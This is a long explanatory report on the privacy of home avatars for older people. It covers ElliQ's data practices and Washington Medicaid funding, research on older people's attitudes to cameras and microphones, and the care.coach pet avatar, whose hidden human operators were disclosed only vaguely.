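# Privacy and Monitoring When a Home Avatar Records Older People's Speech, Video and Emotions

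## What a home avatar records and where the data go

A home avatar is a conversational character, on a screen or in a small tabletop device, that keeps an older person company at home. It has a loudspeaker, a microphone and often a camera. Makers and care agencies offer home avatars chiefly as company for people who live alone and for reminders about medicines, meals and appointments. They also present them as a modest safety measure, since a device that talks with someone every morning can report that something seems wrong. Engineers class home avatars as active and assisted living (AAL) technologies, which are sensors and software that help older people live safely at home for longer.

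These products respond to a clear need. According to ABC News' *A robot is helping an ailing couple stay in their home* (2026), low wages, high turnover and demanding workloads are worsening a shortage of home care aides in the United States just as the oldest baby boomers turn 80.

The character on the screen reveals little about who or what produces its words. In some products, a paid remote operator sees or hears the user and speaks through the avatar, which may take the form of a pet. Washington State offers a similar service without the character. *Technology Support Services* (2025), a leaflet from the state's Department of Social and Health Services (DSHS), describes a specialist at a call centre who watches a client carry out a task and gives reminders along the way.

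In other products, software produces the words. *Building a companion* (Berlinger et al., 2026) describes ElliQ, the main example on the American market, as a "semi-embodied" robot. It shares the room with its user, converses using large language models (the text-generating systems behind chatbots) and detects when the user is present so that it can start a conversation. Research prototypes add emotion recognition, which infers a person's emotional state from signals such as face, voice or posture. *Virtual carers for the elderly* (Garner, Powell and Carr, 2016) reports on one such prototype, RITA, which combined a realistic human face on a screen with stored information about the user and software for detecting and classifying emotion.

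Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Armin and colleagues (2026) define social robots, teleoperated robots and background sensors separately in *Navigating human-robot interaction challenges in private and residential aged care homes*, but observe that real installations often combine them.

A plain care camera sends pictures of a room to a relative or care worker and holds no conversation. A smart speaker such as Amazon's Alexa answers when somebody says its wake word, the name that activates it. A home avatar can sense presence like the camera and take in speech like the speaker, but it also starts conversations. Intuition Robotics, the company that makes ElliQ, emphasises this difference from Alexa, saying that ElliQ finds moments when the user is free, suggests something to do or talk about, and builds on the answers later. Many people who would never bring up a bad night unprompted will mention it to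 a device that asks. Research on cameras and speakers therefore applies well to watching and overhearing, but less well to what people tell a friendly character that engages them in conversation.

### From the microphone to the family

A raw recording is the audio or video itself. Derived data are what software or a person produces from it, such as a transcript, a mood label, a daily summary or an alert. The distinction matters because the two go to different recipients.

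All the data are raw when the device captures them. A smart speaker's software checks incoming sound for the wake word and discards the rest. An avatar that starts conversations must also detect that somebody is in the room before that person speaks, so its sensors are active for much of the day. At this stage the data are only on the device, but the sensors also pick up bystanders, such as a spouse, a visitor or a care worker.

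The device typically sends recordings over the home Wi-Fi to servers that the vendor rents from a cloud company, so both firms can hold the raw recordings. An intruder might also obtain them. Garner and colleagues, who reviewed the security literature, list eavesdropping, altered data and impersonation among the weaknesses of wireless sensor networks. Analysing recordings inside the device, known as on-device processing, can keep the raw recordings in the home.

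Speech recognition then turns the audio into text. The vendor holds this transcript, and any outside firm whose speech recognition or language model it uses may hold it too. The transcript is derived data and leaves out the sounds of the room. It takes up almost no space, and anyone with access can search years of it in seconds, far faster than they could listen to the recordings.

A language model infers what the user wants and composes a reply. Other programs may assign a mood label based on the pitch, pace and pauses of the user's speech, or compare this week's entries with last month's and flag a change. The vendor or its suppliers hold all of these results as derived data, which the user may never see.

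Who sees or hears the older person depends on whether a human or an AI runs the avatar. A remote operator sees or hears the raw feed live, because the job is to respond to it. With an AI-run avatar, people are involved only occasionally, such as when a relative makes a video call, a support agent deals with a fault, or perhaps an engineer reviews conversations that failed.

A system may store raw data or only summaries. Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues recommend that designers store summaries and show blurred or abstracted views where nobody needs the detail. They say care staff and clinicians want findings they can act on and have little use for hours of footage, while families want reassurance. A daughter, nurse or case manager therefore receives summaries and alerts but never the recording. They also warn that these interests can clash, since clinicians may ask for finer detail than residents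 want anyone to have.

In the last stage, the vendor reuses stored conversations, raw or transcribed, to find errors and improve its software, and it may share statistics with partners. This reuse benefits the company and its future customers more than the person who spoke.

In an invented but ordinary example, an 84-year-old woman tells her avatar over breakfast, "I slept badly again." The table shows what happens to her sentence in a system with all of these features, including emotion recognition.

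| Form | What it might contain | Raw or derived | Who can hold it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Audio | Two seconds of speech, with the radio and a visitor's cough behind it | Raw | Device, vendor, cloud company; a remote operator hears it live |
| Transcript | "I slept badly again" | Derived | Vendor, cloud company, speech or language-model supplier |
| Voice features | Pitch, loudness, pace, pauses | Derived | Vendor, emotion-recognition supplier |
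| Mood label | "Low mood, 70% confidence" | Derived | Vendor, emotion-recognition supplier |
| Log entry | "Sleep: poor. Third report this week" | Derived | Vendor, cloud company, care provider with access |
| Message | "Your mother has reported poor sleep three times this week" | Derived | Vendor, messaging service, daughter |

The woman spoke four words about one night. Because she said "again", the software searched earlier entries and added a pattern to the log. The mood label differs from the pattern because she said nothing about her mood, and she may have been grumbling cheerfully. Deleting the audio after analysis sounds more private, but if the vendor does so, nobody can check the label against her voice. Her daughter would have noticed her tone at once over the telephone, but the sentence she receives doesn't convey it.

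Derived data show less of the room than the recording does, but they reveal more of someone's conclusions about the person in it and are shared more widely.

### What ElliQ senses, keeps and shares

ElliQ looks like a small table lamp with a swivelling head and comes with a tablet screen. Its maker, Intuition Robotics, has listed four microphones, two cameras and a temperature sensor among the device's parts.

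According to Intuition Robotics' *ElliQ Privacy Policy* (2025), the device's cameras and microphones monitor the surroundings and ambient sound to detect whether the user is near, pick up spoken instructions and help determine when to start a conversation. A ring of light indicates that the microphone is on. The company may collect the contents of conversations as text, audio or video, along with recordings and transcripts of the user's dealings with its staff. It may also collect location, sleeping habits, food and water intake, medication, test results, diagnoses and anything it infers from how a person uses the device. The company stores all these data in cloud storage provided by outside firms.

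Possible recipients of the data include hosting and analytics firms, vendors that also use the information for their own purposes, a future buyer of the company, and police or courts. The user can also link other services to the account. The company gives the example of a caregiver who can then see the medication routine. In an emergency, the company may share personal information with others without telling the user. It may also give anonymised information to universities, research groups and advertisers. The company itself uses the data for purposes that include product development and promotional messages.

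The company keeps personal information for at least six years after a customer leaves. To have the data deleted, a user must withdraw consent and notify customer support, not just return the device. The company promises to then delete everything except what it needs for legal reasons.

On its page of customer questions, Intuition Robotics gives a simpler account, and in places the two are hard to square:

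- Customers read there that "ElliQ is the only one that has access to the information ElliQ collects". The policy provides for cloud hosts, contractors and the other recipients above.
- The company tells customers that the cameras never record them and work as a motion detector, except during video calls and selfies. Its policy allows for video among the conversation data it collects. The Robot Report also describes a newer feature in which ElliQ uses its camera to assess balance and the risk of falls, which takes a good deal more than detecting motion.
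- The company calls itself "HIPAA compliant", a reference to the main US law on the privacy of medical records. In the policy it states that HIPAA does not apply to ElliQ and promises its best reasonable efforts to follow the same rules voluntarily.
- Relatives and caregivers, customers read, receive information only on the user's explicit instruction. In an annex to the policy, the company reserves the right to give relatives involved in a user's care the relevant health information without prior authorisation.

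The company tells customers that an idle ElliQ listens only for its name and records nothing, and that its microphones stay open for a few seconds after it asks a question. That is compatible with constant monitoring of the surroundings, provided the device senses without storing. On other points where the policy and the company's statements to customers seem to conflict, the policy is the better guide to what the company is allowed to do, because it forms part of the terms a user accepts, though the company could do much less in practice.

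The range of derived data has grown faster than the set of sensors. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Intuition Robotics secures Medicaid coverage for social AI robot ElliQ in Washington*, which draws mostly on the company for these details, ElliQ now continually estimates how well the user manages tasks such as shopping and housework, flags changes in behaviour, and administers the PHQ-2 and GAD-2, two-question screening tests for depression and anxiety. When the user's condition seems to have changed, it sends clinicians what the company calls a "check-engine-light" alert, suggesting an assessment. The privacy policy does not mention emotion recognition from face or voice. A depression score based on spoken answers is still a record of the user's mood, although the user at least knows what was asked.

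### How Washington State pays for it

Customers who buy ElliQ themselves pay an enrolment fee of $249.99 and then a monthly subscription. In *ElliQ, the AI Smart Care Device, to Help Washington Medicaid Recipients* (2026), a press release of 18 March, Intuition Robotics announced that ElliQ would be available to people in Washington State who receive care at home under Roads to Community Living or Community First Choice. Both are programmes of Medicaid, the public insurance for people on low incomes. In a July headline, the company referred to "landmark statewide reimbursement" in Washington (Intuition Robotics, 2026).

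The state's own documents confirm half of this. Washington State DSHS's *Roads to Community Living*, a July 2025 manual for case managers, lists a service called "Smart Care Companion" with a billing code, SA077_U2, and a link for referring clients to ElliQ. The manual limits the service to clients of Roads to Community Living, a federally funded demonstration project that serves people for 365 days after they move out of a hospital or nursing facility.

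Community First Choice is a standing programme for people who would otherwise need care in an institution. Washington State DSHS's manual, *Community First Choice (CFC)* (2025), does not list a smart care companion among the programme's services. ElliQ would fit badly under the assistive-technology benefit, which pays up to $550 a year, excludes monthly subscriptions and does not cover "video surveillance or recording of client". But the manual dates from November 2025, four months before the announcement, and the state may since have added the device under a separate heading. Intuition Robotics' *Meet ElliQ*, a page for Washington case managers that bears the department's logo, names both programmes, but the only evidence that the larger one, Community First Choice, covers ElliQ still comes from the company.

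A pilot in two rural counties, Grays Harbor and Pacific, preceded the state's decision. Intuition Robotics reports that participants used ElliQ 60 times a day on average and that 95% reported reduced loneliness. A smaller share, 43%, said they felt safer, less lonely and less anxious because of the device and its links to family and services. These are users' own reports, and the company published them without the number of participants or a comparison group, so they are better evidence that people used and liked the device than that it reduced loneliness. The University of Texas Medical Branch may provide more evidence, as it was recruiting older people in October for a study of ElliQ as a help in managing health at home (UTMB, 2026). The safety purpose should be read narrowly, since Intuition Robotics tells customers that ElliQ is not an emergency device and that the company did not design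 it for people with severe cognitive impairment.

Sixty exchanges a day come to about 22,000 a year, any of which may leave a log entry. Public funding increases the number of parties with an interest in these exchanges. Dor Skuler, chief executive of the company that makes ElliQ, told Fierce Healthcare that the company had to shift its case from ElliQ's benefits for older adults to its return on investment for health plans and other payers, which he said required many new features. The Robot Report notes that ElliQ's tracking of a person's independence can go to Medicaid or long-term care providers. Unlike a private customer, who need only enjoy the companion, a payer wants evidence that the user is coping at home, and that evidence consists of derived data.

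Intuition Robotics also collects data before the device arrives. Applicants fill in a form on its *Check your eligibility now* page, and the company sends their details to the state. If no programme is open to them, they go on a waiting list and receive a discount code for buying ElliQ themselves.

Washington State DSHS's *Policy 4.26 Assistive Technology* (2026), which covers people with developmental disabilities, requires case managers to discuss live video, tracking and the storage of private information with clients before they receive a device. The client must consent and is responsible for managing those features afterwards. The smart care companion entry in the Roads to Community Living manual guides case managers through referral, payment and the notice of appeal rights, but does not include this privacy discussion.

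## What privacy means at home, and what older people say about losing it

Washington's case managers must discuss live video and stored information with some clients before a device arrives. This discussion is harder than it sounds because losing privacy can mean several things, and a person who minds one may not mind another.

### Kinds of privacy

Philosophers and lawyers often distinguish informational, physical and decisional privacy. Informational privacy is control over who learns what about oneself. A widow loses some of it when the company behind her avatar stores her complaints about her son. Physical privacy is freedom from unwanted observation of one's body and intrusion into one's space. She loses some when a camera films her on the way from the bath, even if nobody keeps the footage. Decisional privacy is freedom to run one's life without interference. She loses some when her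 son reads that she had biscuits for dinner and starts ordering meals for her.

Records also reveal more as they accumulate. *Privacy at Home* (Schulz, Herstad and Holone, 2018), which discusses sensors and robots in older people's homes, gives the example of telephone calls. A list of everyone a person has ever called, with times and durations, reveals far more about her than the fact that she made one call. In the same way, three years of small talk such as "I slept badly again" would amount to a medical history if an avatar recorded it.

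The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that fit the context it came from, rather than on secrecy or control. She calls this condition contextual integrity. Every setting, whether a doctor's surgery, a bank or a family kitchen, has norms about who may tell what to whom. Judging a particular flow requires specifying whom the information is about, who sends it, who receives it, what kind of information it is, and on what terms it is shared, such as in confidence or for sale. A patient who tells her doctor about her insomnia loses no privacy, but she does if the doctor then mentions it to a bridge club.

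It is hard to say what the norms are for a home avatar. The woman at breakfast is talking to a device that chats like a friend and keeps a log like a nurse's, and a company stores what it records. A friend might tell her daughter about the bad nights out of concern, while a nurse would write them in a chart that the daughter cannot read. People have had centuries to work out what friends and nurses may repeat, but only a few years to do the same for talking devices. Nissenbaum's account shows that there is much more to ask about than whether the data is safe, but it cannot supply the missing norms.

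### Secure but not private

Security means keeping data away from people who have no permission to see or alter it. Privacy also concerns whether the people with permission should have it. Suppose an avatar films an 84-year-old woman's bedroom and sends the video to her daughter, encrypted so that only the daughter can view it. The video is secure, but there is still a privacy problem because the daughter can watch her mother undress, use a commode or cry.

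Even with encryption, the system still sends intimate images of the mother to one of her children, and most people don't expect pictures of their bedroom to be shared that way. The mother may also begin to behave differently, going to bed earlier than she likes or discouraging a friend who used to stay the night.

Whether anybody has wronged her depends on how the camera got there and who controls it. If she fell out of bed last month, asked for the camera herself and can switch it off, she has given up some privacy but nobody has violated it. If she came home from hospital to find that her daughter had installed it, the same encrypted video is an intrusion.

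Older people worry about what both strangers and relatives could learn from their data. In *Emerging Technologies and Vulnerabilities in Older Adults Without Cognitive Impairments*, Fasoli, De Luca and colleagues (2026) cite one person who imagined a burglar seeing the data and coming while the house was empty. They also cite people who feared that relatives might end up "knowing too much". Better security, such as encryption, would help with the first worry but not the second.

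### What older people say

Most of the research concerns devices that monitor people without talking to them. *Barriers and Facilitators to Older Adults' Acceptance* (Tham, Brady and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 50 studies of camera systems for people aged 60 and over living in their own homes. More than half of the studies were purely qualitative, samples ranged from 5 to 756 people, and all but four studies came from Western countries. The reviewers identified 28 barriers to acceptance and ranked worries about privacy and data protection first. The ranking is rough because they measured importance by how often a theme came up and did not grade the quality of the studies.

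Some people in these studies refused cameras outright, whatever the promised benefits. Others minded them less in kitchens and living rooms than in bathrooms and bedrooms, although some who were afraid of falling wanted the bathroom covered too. Many were happy for family to look, but others wanted only health professionals to see. *Eyes on privacy* (Maidhof, Offermann and Ziefle, 2023) found that, for video in the home, what the person is doing matters as well as the room. One participant objected that somebody would find out from the device about "my little granny nap", a complaint about having to account for the nap rather than about revealing a secret.

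Many older people also see cameras as something for the future. In one study that Tham and colleagues cite, 95.5% agreed that camera systems would be useful later in life, but 25.3% thought they would be useful now, and 15.5% were willing to use one now.

Fasoli and colleagues covered a wider range of technologies, namely wearables, home sensors, tablets and robots. They reviewed 70 qualitative publications about people over 65 without cognitive impairment. They searched the literature in March 2022, before chatbots built on large language models came into general use. The themes they counted match the kinds of privacy above fairly well.

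| Theme | Closest kind of privacy | Publications, of 70 | Effect that participants described |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality of personal data | Informational | 24 | Negative in all 24 |
| Control and surveillance | Physical and decisional | 19 | Mostly negative in 16, mixed in 2, positive in 1 |
| Integrity and identity, including intrusion into personal space | Physical | 9 | Negative in all 9 |
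| Making one's own decisions | Decisional | 14 | Positive in some, negative in others |

These figures count publications, so they show how common a theme is in the research, not how many people share the feeling. One participant compared home monitoring to East Germany, where "everyone watched everyone else". The effects on decisions are more balanced, because being able to open the blinds and see who is at the door without getting up gives a person some added control over her home.

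One of the 70 publications dealt with ElliQ. One participant liked that it "breaks the silence of the day", while others found it cold, demeaning or too talkative. The remarks about ElliQ that Fasoli and colleagues quote are mostly about how it behaves. People judging a companion seem to think first about whether they want its company, and may not mention what happens to the recordings unless an interviewer asks.

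Older people express less worry when asked about voice assistants. Spangler, Driesse and colleagues (2021), in *Privacy Concerns Among Older Adults Using Voice Assistant Systems*, surveyed 55 people with an average age of 73. Slightly more than half had mild cognitive impairment. About 71% believed that companies used their data with consent, and 67% that the data were properly stored. Spangler and colleagues conclude that older adults have no significant privacy concerns about using these systems. But in the same survey, 85% thought the data needed a high level of protection, 71% wanted new privacy regulations, and only 43% were comfortable with monitoring of their daily activities. Everyone surveyed had also agreed to join a study of voice assistants, so the sample probably excluded the people who most dislike the devices.

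*Attitudes, Privacy, and Adoption Barriers in the AgeTech Sector* (Wrigley, 2026), from the American non-profit Future of Privacy Forum, is the closest thing to a poll about home avatars. It reports on surveys in March 2026 of 1,000 Americans aged 55 and over and, separately, 1,005 people who look after an older adult. Each respondent read about two of four invented products. One was Alfie, an AI companion that converses, gives reminders, checks on the user's health and lets relatives "look in" through a camera on the television. Only 28.5% of the older respondents said they would be comfortable using it, compared with 43.9% of the caregivers, the widest gap for any of the products. More of the older respondents, 45.0%, said they would be comfortable with a pill dispenser that alerts caregivers to missed doses. Wrigley attributes Alfie's low rating to the caregiver's camera, which is plausible,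 but nobody rated an Alfie without a camera, so the ratings cannot separate dislike of the camera from dislike of the talking companion.

Relatives, who often buy these devices, see them differently from older people. For *Is it always watching?*, Bell, Kwesi and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 American adults, with an average age of 46, about a home robot that recognises faces and voices. Most were comfortable with buying one for an elderly family member, and one thought it would make "a really good watchdog" for his mother. Only a few had privacy or security worries about an older person using it, mainly that the robot might coax sensitive information out of them, whereas most had such worries about a child using it. Bell and colleagues warn that elderly people may feel differently, and Wrigley's figures suggest that they do.

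### Cameras and microphones

Tham and colleagues found several studies in which older people accepted microphones or motion sensors in their homes but unanimously refused cameras. Much of the objection is to having their bodies seen. A woman who chooses not to mention her incontinence still can't keep a camera from recording her body when she walks past it. People also know what camera footage looks like and can imagine a particular person watching it. They probably find it harder to imagine a program searching a transcript.

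The preference is sound for physical privacy, since a stolen picture of somebody naked is worse to have in circulation than stolen small talk. It is a much less reliable guide to informational privacy, because speech contains diagnoses, bank details and opinions of the neighbours. A microphone also needs no line of sight, so it picks up an argument in the next room, and the recording can end up as a searchable transcript.

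Speech also reveals things that the speaker did not mean to disclose. Spangler and colleagues drew their 55 respondents from a project on detecting early cognitive decline through voice assistants. Video of the same people sitting silently would probably reveal less about their memory.

In one of the publications that Fasoli and colleagues reviewed, a few older participants feared that somebody would use a smart speaker to listen to their private conversations. People mostly ask a smart speaker for music or the time, but a home avatar asks its owner how she slept and whether her son has called. If she tapes over the camera because it bothers her most, the microphone stays on, and it may collect more information about her than the camera did.

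### Hiding from a camera and from a robot

People do not always act on what they tell researchers about privacy. *Older Adults Engage in Privacy Enhancing Behaviors* (Caine, Šabanović and Carter, 2012) reports an experiment on what older people do when they have something to hide. The researchers recruited 18 people aged 69 to 88 from a retirement community, all white and living independently, and brought them one at a time to a five-room house that Indiana University uses for research. Each participant named someone who could be their caregiver and imagined that this person was monitoring them. The researchers then asked them to prepare a surprise birthday party for that caregiver.

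The tasks included telephoning a guest, hanging a banner, receiving flowers at the door, icing a cupcake and putting on a "Happy Birthday" T-shirt. The researchers randomly assigned six people to each of three devices: a camera on the wall, a squat robot about 40 centimetres across that stayed in one place with a webcam on top, and the same robot steered by an assistant with a remote control so that it followed the participant around the room.

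Four of the six people with the wall camera hid something, compared with one of six with each robot. The researchers had expected the moving robot to make people most aware of being watched, and therefore most careful. Those with the camera covered the lens with a painting or tape, worked behind the furniture, moved the party to another room and walked backwards so that the camera would not see the T-shirt. Three censored what they said on the telephone, and one explained, "I avoided saying when it was or what it was about."

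The gap between 67% and 17% is weaker evidence than it looks. Caine and colleagues used Fisher's exact test to compare four of six people in the camera group with two of twelve in the two robot groups combined. They report p = .057 and call the difference significant, although the usual threshold is .05. Their test was also one-sided, counting only outcomes where the camera group hides more, even though they had predicted the opposite. A two-sided test on the same numbers gives about .11, so the gap could well be due to chance.

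The interviews afterwards did not establish why the robots made fewer people guarded. Participants understood that the robots could see, but several assumed the caregiver would not be watching at that moment, others had not thought of hiding, and one said of the moving robot, "I paid no attention to it."

Participants also rated how comfortable they would be doing various things at home, without the device before the session and with it afterward. Comfort with having sex with a partner fell by about five points on average in the camera group and by almost as much with the stationary robot, but by only half a point with the moving one. The researchers suggest that people may have thought they could send the moving robot out of the room. Participants also said they would be more comfortable exercising or dancing with a device there, perhaps because somebody would see them if they fell.

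A tabletop avatar most resembles the stationary robot, since both have a camera in a body that stays in place. If the difference is real, a friendly-looking device may make people less guarded even though it captures no less than a plain camera. Neither robot spoke, so the experiment cannot show whether conversation would make people less guarded still. Hiding a birthday cake from a relative for half an hour is also very different from living with a device for years. The experiment does show that some older people will go to considerable trouble to keep a secret from a camera, including watching what they say.

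### Trading privacy for staying at home

Many defences of home monitoring come down to a short argument:

1. Older people would rather live at home with less privacy than move into a care home.
2. Monitoring lets them stay at home.
3. They choose the monitoring freely.
4. Monitoring is therefore acceptable.

The preference for staying at home has the most evidence behind it. Tham and colleagues found it in study after study, and one participant called the nursing home "a dirty word". Even so, people usually attached conditions to giving up privacy. One would accept monitoring if it were "a real alternative to a retirement home". Most were also imagining themselves as frailer than they were, and it is easy to agree to give up privacy in a future one has not yet reached.

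Many participants were also imagining the equipment. *Acceptance and Privacy Perceptions Toward Video-based Active and Assisted Living Technologies* (Mujirishvili, Maidhof and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 22 studies of video systems. In nine of them, participants had no direct contact with the technology before answering questions about privacy and acceptance, a weakness that *I Don’t Want to Become a Number* (Mujirishvili, Fedosov and colleagues, 2024) points out. These participants could have overestimated or underestimated how much the equipment would bother them. Tham and colleagues cite long-term studies in which people stopped noticing the equipment, but also one in which everyone who gave up the system did so because cameras made them uneasy or panicky.

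These studies record people's attitudes to monitoring but do not measure care home admissions, so they cannot establish whether monitoring lets people stay at home. Some participants doubted that cameras would keep them out of residential care, and in two studies people feared that relatives would use the system's information to decide on an early move. That fear is reasonable, because a daughter who reads that her mother has slept badly three times this week has a new reason to worry, and worried families look at care homes. ElliQ's maker says the companion is not an emergency device, and any claim that such a product lets people stay at home needs evidence on admissions.

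People can choose freely only if they know what they are choosing. Roughly half of Wrigley's respondents could not tell whether the products they read about respected users' privacy, and developers do little to help them find out. For *Mapping emerging technologies in aged care*, Fasoli, Beretta and colleagues (2023) read the websites of 222 technologies for older people, including ElliQ. They found plenty about safety and independence, but the developers did not report threats to privacy, so the researchers had to identify these themselves.

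The person choosing may also not be the older person. Among Wrigley's caregivers, 65% held at least some of the older person's logins, while 68.8% of the older respondents said they shared none. The two samples are not the same families, and many of the older respondents probably had no caregiver, so the mismatch is weaker evidence than Wrigley suggests. Wrigley also states that about 79% of older adults reject the idea of a caregiver consenting for them, but the published questionnaire asked whether a caregiver had ever done so, not whether they would accept it. The login figure does show that many caregivers could click "I agree" on an older person's behalf.

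People must also be able to say no later, or say yes to only part of the system. In *Control Matters in Elder Care Technology*, a survey of 825 Americans, 496 of them over 64, most people rated each of five ways of controlling monitoring technology as very or extremely important, but products did not currently offer them. According to *Introduction to Large Language Models (LLMs) for dementia care and research*, people with dementia and their supporters both ranked data privacy, transparency and deletion above every other feature of such tools. Yet those providing care may disagree about whether to honor a request to stop. Zhong and Schmiedel (2025), in *Which Values Matter to Socially Assistive Robots in Elder Care Settings?*, describe a study that asked about an older adult who tells a robot to stop filming in the bathroom. Medical staff were concerned for the person's dignity and wanted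 to respect the request at once, while caregivers thought that watching was necessary for their job.

Older people can accept a camera without freely choosing it. Tham and colleagues recommend hiding or shrinking cameras where possible, because visible ones carry a stigma and people prefer equipment they can forget. But a person who has forgotten the camera behind the mirror will report few privacy concerns without having agreed to anything new. Tham and colleagues also describe a study in which older people preferred systems without cameras until the researchers asked them to imagine a dangerous situation, such as a fall. They may have sensibly changed their minds after considering the facts, but a salesperson could use the same method to sell a camera to someone who did not want one.

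Even if all the premises hold, the argument justifies only as much monitoring as staying at home requires. A good part of what a home avatar collects serves conversation, product development or a payer's accounts. A man who accepts a fall detector so that he can stay at home has not thereby agreed to let a health plan keep a depression score on him. He also cannot give up a visiting neighbour's privacy.

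### The case for the trade

People who think monitoring is worth accepting in order to stay at home have good replies to some of these objections. Adults often have to choose between imperfect options, and the choices are still theirs. If a woman of 84 who understands the device would rather have a camera in her kitchen than a room in an institution, refusing her the camera to protect her privacy replaces her priorities with someone else's. Zhong and Schmiedel cite focus groups in which older people and carers ranked autonomy above other values, except when safety was at risk.

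Residential care, the alternative to being monitored at home, is not very private either. In three of the studies that Tham and colleagues reviewed, some older people thought that a home with cameras offered more privacy than a care home, where other residents wander in and out. Care home staff also enter people's rooms and bathe them. An avatar at home may seem more private by comparison.

Research on perceived benefits also favours monitoring. Fasoli and colleagues found 36 publications in which participants discussed physical frailty, and 33 of them reported that technology helped, mostly by making people feel that somebody would notice a fall or an illness. In summarising earlier work, Mujirishvili and colleagues describe participants who thought living in the home they preferred was worth some loss of privacy, and others who worried less when the technology might save their lives. Several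 people who had dismissed such devices saw a need for them after a fall or a stroke.

Some of those most in need describe being watched as help rather than an intrusion, as in the title of *I had eyes on me to help me*, a study of trust in passive monitoring. Its 30 participants all had mild cognitive impairment and lived alone. About three-quarters were Black or African American, a group largely missing from the Indiana experiment and from the voice-assistant survey, where 93% of respondents were white. Without a monitoring device, a person who lives alone may have nobody to notice when something is wrong.

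These replies are strongest when the danger is physical and the monitoring is narrow, as with a fall detector that a person asked for and can turn off. They are weaker for a companion that records conversation all day, because its main benefit is company rather than safety. Company may also be worth some loss of privacy, but few of these studies asked anyone about that trade-off.

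## Who watches: remote staff, family and care providers

Accepting a monitoring device also means accepting the people who see what it records. A woman may be glad for a nurse to know that she skipped her pills but furious if her son finds out.

Sociologists use "surveillance" to mean watching people in order to influence or manage them. A remote operator who looks in every quarter of an hour to get the user to drink more water is carrying out surveillance, even if nothing is recorded. Months of stored camera footage that nobody opens could be stolen, but storing it is not surveillance in this sense because nobody is using it to manage anyone.

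Care is hard to distinguish from surveillance because it involves so much watching. A nurse who watches a man swallow his tablet means to influence him, so her watching fits the definition of surveillance, though he may be grateful for it. It is also care if she does it for his benefit and pays attention to what he wants, for example by asking why he grimaced. Watching is surveillance without care when the watcher needs something the man does not, such as a complete record of doses for a drug he would like to stop taking.

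Monitoring can change people's behaviour even when nobody intends it to. KFF Health News' *When the Eye on Older Patients Is a Camera* describes a woman who stopped falling asleep in her recliner because her monitoring system would send her family a false alert when she did.

The benefits and risks of monitoring depend heavily on who is watching. A paid stranger has no say in where the user lives, and some people would rather have a stranger than a son see them in the bath. But the user has no way to judge the stranger's character, and the stranger could use what he hears to defraud her. A daughter knows her mother well enough to tell a bad mood from an illness, but she may also be the person who decides that her mother can no longer live alone. Care agency staff have training, but their employer's rules may oblige them to act on problems they see.

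A public body or insurer can change a person's life by deciding what to fund, even if it never looks at a picture of anyone. In slides on the risks of monitoring older people, Berridge (2021) warns that data may reveal that someone is not following treatment or is doing something risky, which may lead to higher premiums or a refusal of coverage.

### The people behind the pet

The best-documented case of a hidden watcher involves care.coach, an American company that supplies a tablet showing a cartoon dog or cat. When the user strokes the animal on the screen, a worker elsewhere receives an alert and opens the tablet's camera and microphone. The worker types a reply, and a synthetic voice speaks it while the animal's mouth moves. Several workers take turns talking to each user, but the pet always looks and sounds the same. The workers read one another's notes, so one can ask how yesterday's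 film was even if the user told a different worker about the plan to see it.

*The digital puppy that keeps seniors out of nursing homes* (Smiley, 2017), a Wired article, describes the care.coach service from the perspectives of a client and the remote staff. Jim Anderson, a 91-year-old inventor with Alzheimer's disease, lived in a lakeside cottage in Minnesota and refused to move to a nursing home. In 2013 his daughter Arlyn signed up for care.coach at about $200 a month, the price of nine hours of help at home. Jim named his German shepherd avatar Pony.

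Rodrigo Rochin, one of the people behind Pony, worked from his home office in Monterrey, Mexico. He was one of a dozen contractors, most of them in the Philippines, Venezuela or Mexico. If a user asked where the pet was, he would answer, "Here with you." About every 15 minutes Pony woke and looked for Jim, calling his name if he was out of view. The workers read Jim poetry, complimented him after watching him shave, and told him they loved him. They also kept a log, partly in the dog's voice, which Arlyn read several times a week.

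By default, the app tells new users that somebody is watching, but when a relative is the customer, the family decides whether to tell them. Arlyn did not tell her father because, she said, doing so "would have blown the whole charm of it". A nurse at a rehabilitation clinic once exclaimed within Jim's hearing that someone overseas was looking at them, but Arlyn does not know whether he remembered. Youa Vang, one of his regular carers, did not have dementia, but she had not realised that a stranger could watch her at work. She had assumed that Pony was "like Siri". When she found out, she said that knowing at the time might have left her "a little more creeped out".

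### Vague on purpose

*Ethical Issues Raised by the Introduction of Artificial Companions to Older Adults* (Portacolone, Halpern and colleagues, 2020) examines how this company's users, many of them with cognitive impairment, find out about the workers. In April 2018, Elena Portacolone asked the developer, at a public seminar where he presented the product, who was responsible for telling users. He replied that the avatar introduces itself as "powered by a team of professionals" and that users could infer the rest from the lens and from a sticker that mentions audio and video streaming for monitoring.

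Neither the introduction nor the sticker makes clear that a person is watching the user through the pet. A user could easily take the "team of professionals" to be the engineers who wrote the software. When Portacolone raised this, the developer answered, "It's slightly on purpose that the disclosure is slightly vague." He called the matter a grey area and said the company left it partly to caregivers to decide how to explain the service.

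Portacolone also interviewed two people at a health care organisation that gave the pet to its patients. One said staff briefly mention that there is a person to talk to, but do not dwell on it with anxious patients. Hearing that the device watches them around the clock, she said, would make them more anxious. She said most patients do not understand the technology, so staff "kind of dumb down" that part. She wondered whether it matters to someone with cognitive impairment if a live person or a computer is answering.

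As a result, a user may never find out who is watching. The developer leaves the explanation to caregivers, the care organisation softens it to avoid distress, and a daughter like Arlyn withholds it out of kindness. Each has a reason that sounds decent, and none has to take responsibility for leaving the user uninformed.

Portacolone and colleagues identify three ways the pet can deceive someone with cognitive impairment. She may not know, or may have forgotten, that people guide it. She may believe that the pet loves her, when a stranger typed the words. She may also think the pet is a real animal. Not knowing about the people does the most direct harm to her privacy. Most of us would undress or read a bank letter aloud in front of a dog but not a stranger, and a woman who thinks she is alone with a dog cannot decide what to hide from the people watching. Believing that the pet loves her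 gives her a reason to confide more. Portacolone and colleagues point out that a worker could exploit this closeness to get financial information from her, though they report no case of it.

They also raise the objection that some users may know the dog is not a real dog and enjoy the pretence, as people enjoy Mickey Mouse. That is surely true of some users, but a person can only play along with a pretence she knows about, so the objection does not support keeping the truth from her.

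They conclude that the ethical problems outweigh the pet's many benefits. They recommend that companions for people with cognitive impairment look like robots rather than pets and do not simulate affection. They also want clear rules on who must seek consent and renew it.

The evidence behind this case is narrow: two interviews with staff of one organisation, one seminar, the company's website and press articles chosen to illustrate the ethical issues. Portacolone and colleagues interviewed no users. Smiley's article is one of their main press sources, so Jim's story, which appears in both, is a single case. The quotations are good evidence of how the developer and one care provider thought about disclosure in 2018, but they don't show how many users were unaware of the workers, or how many would have minded.

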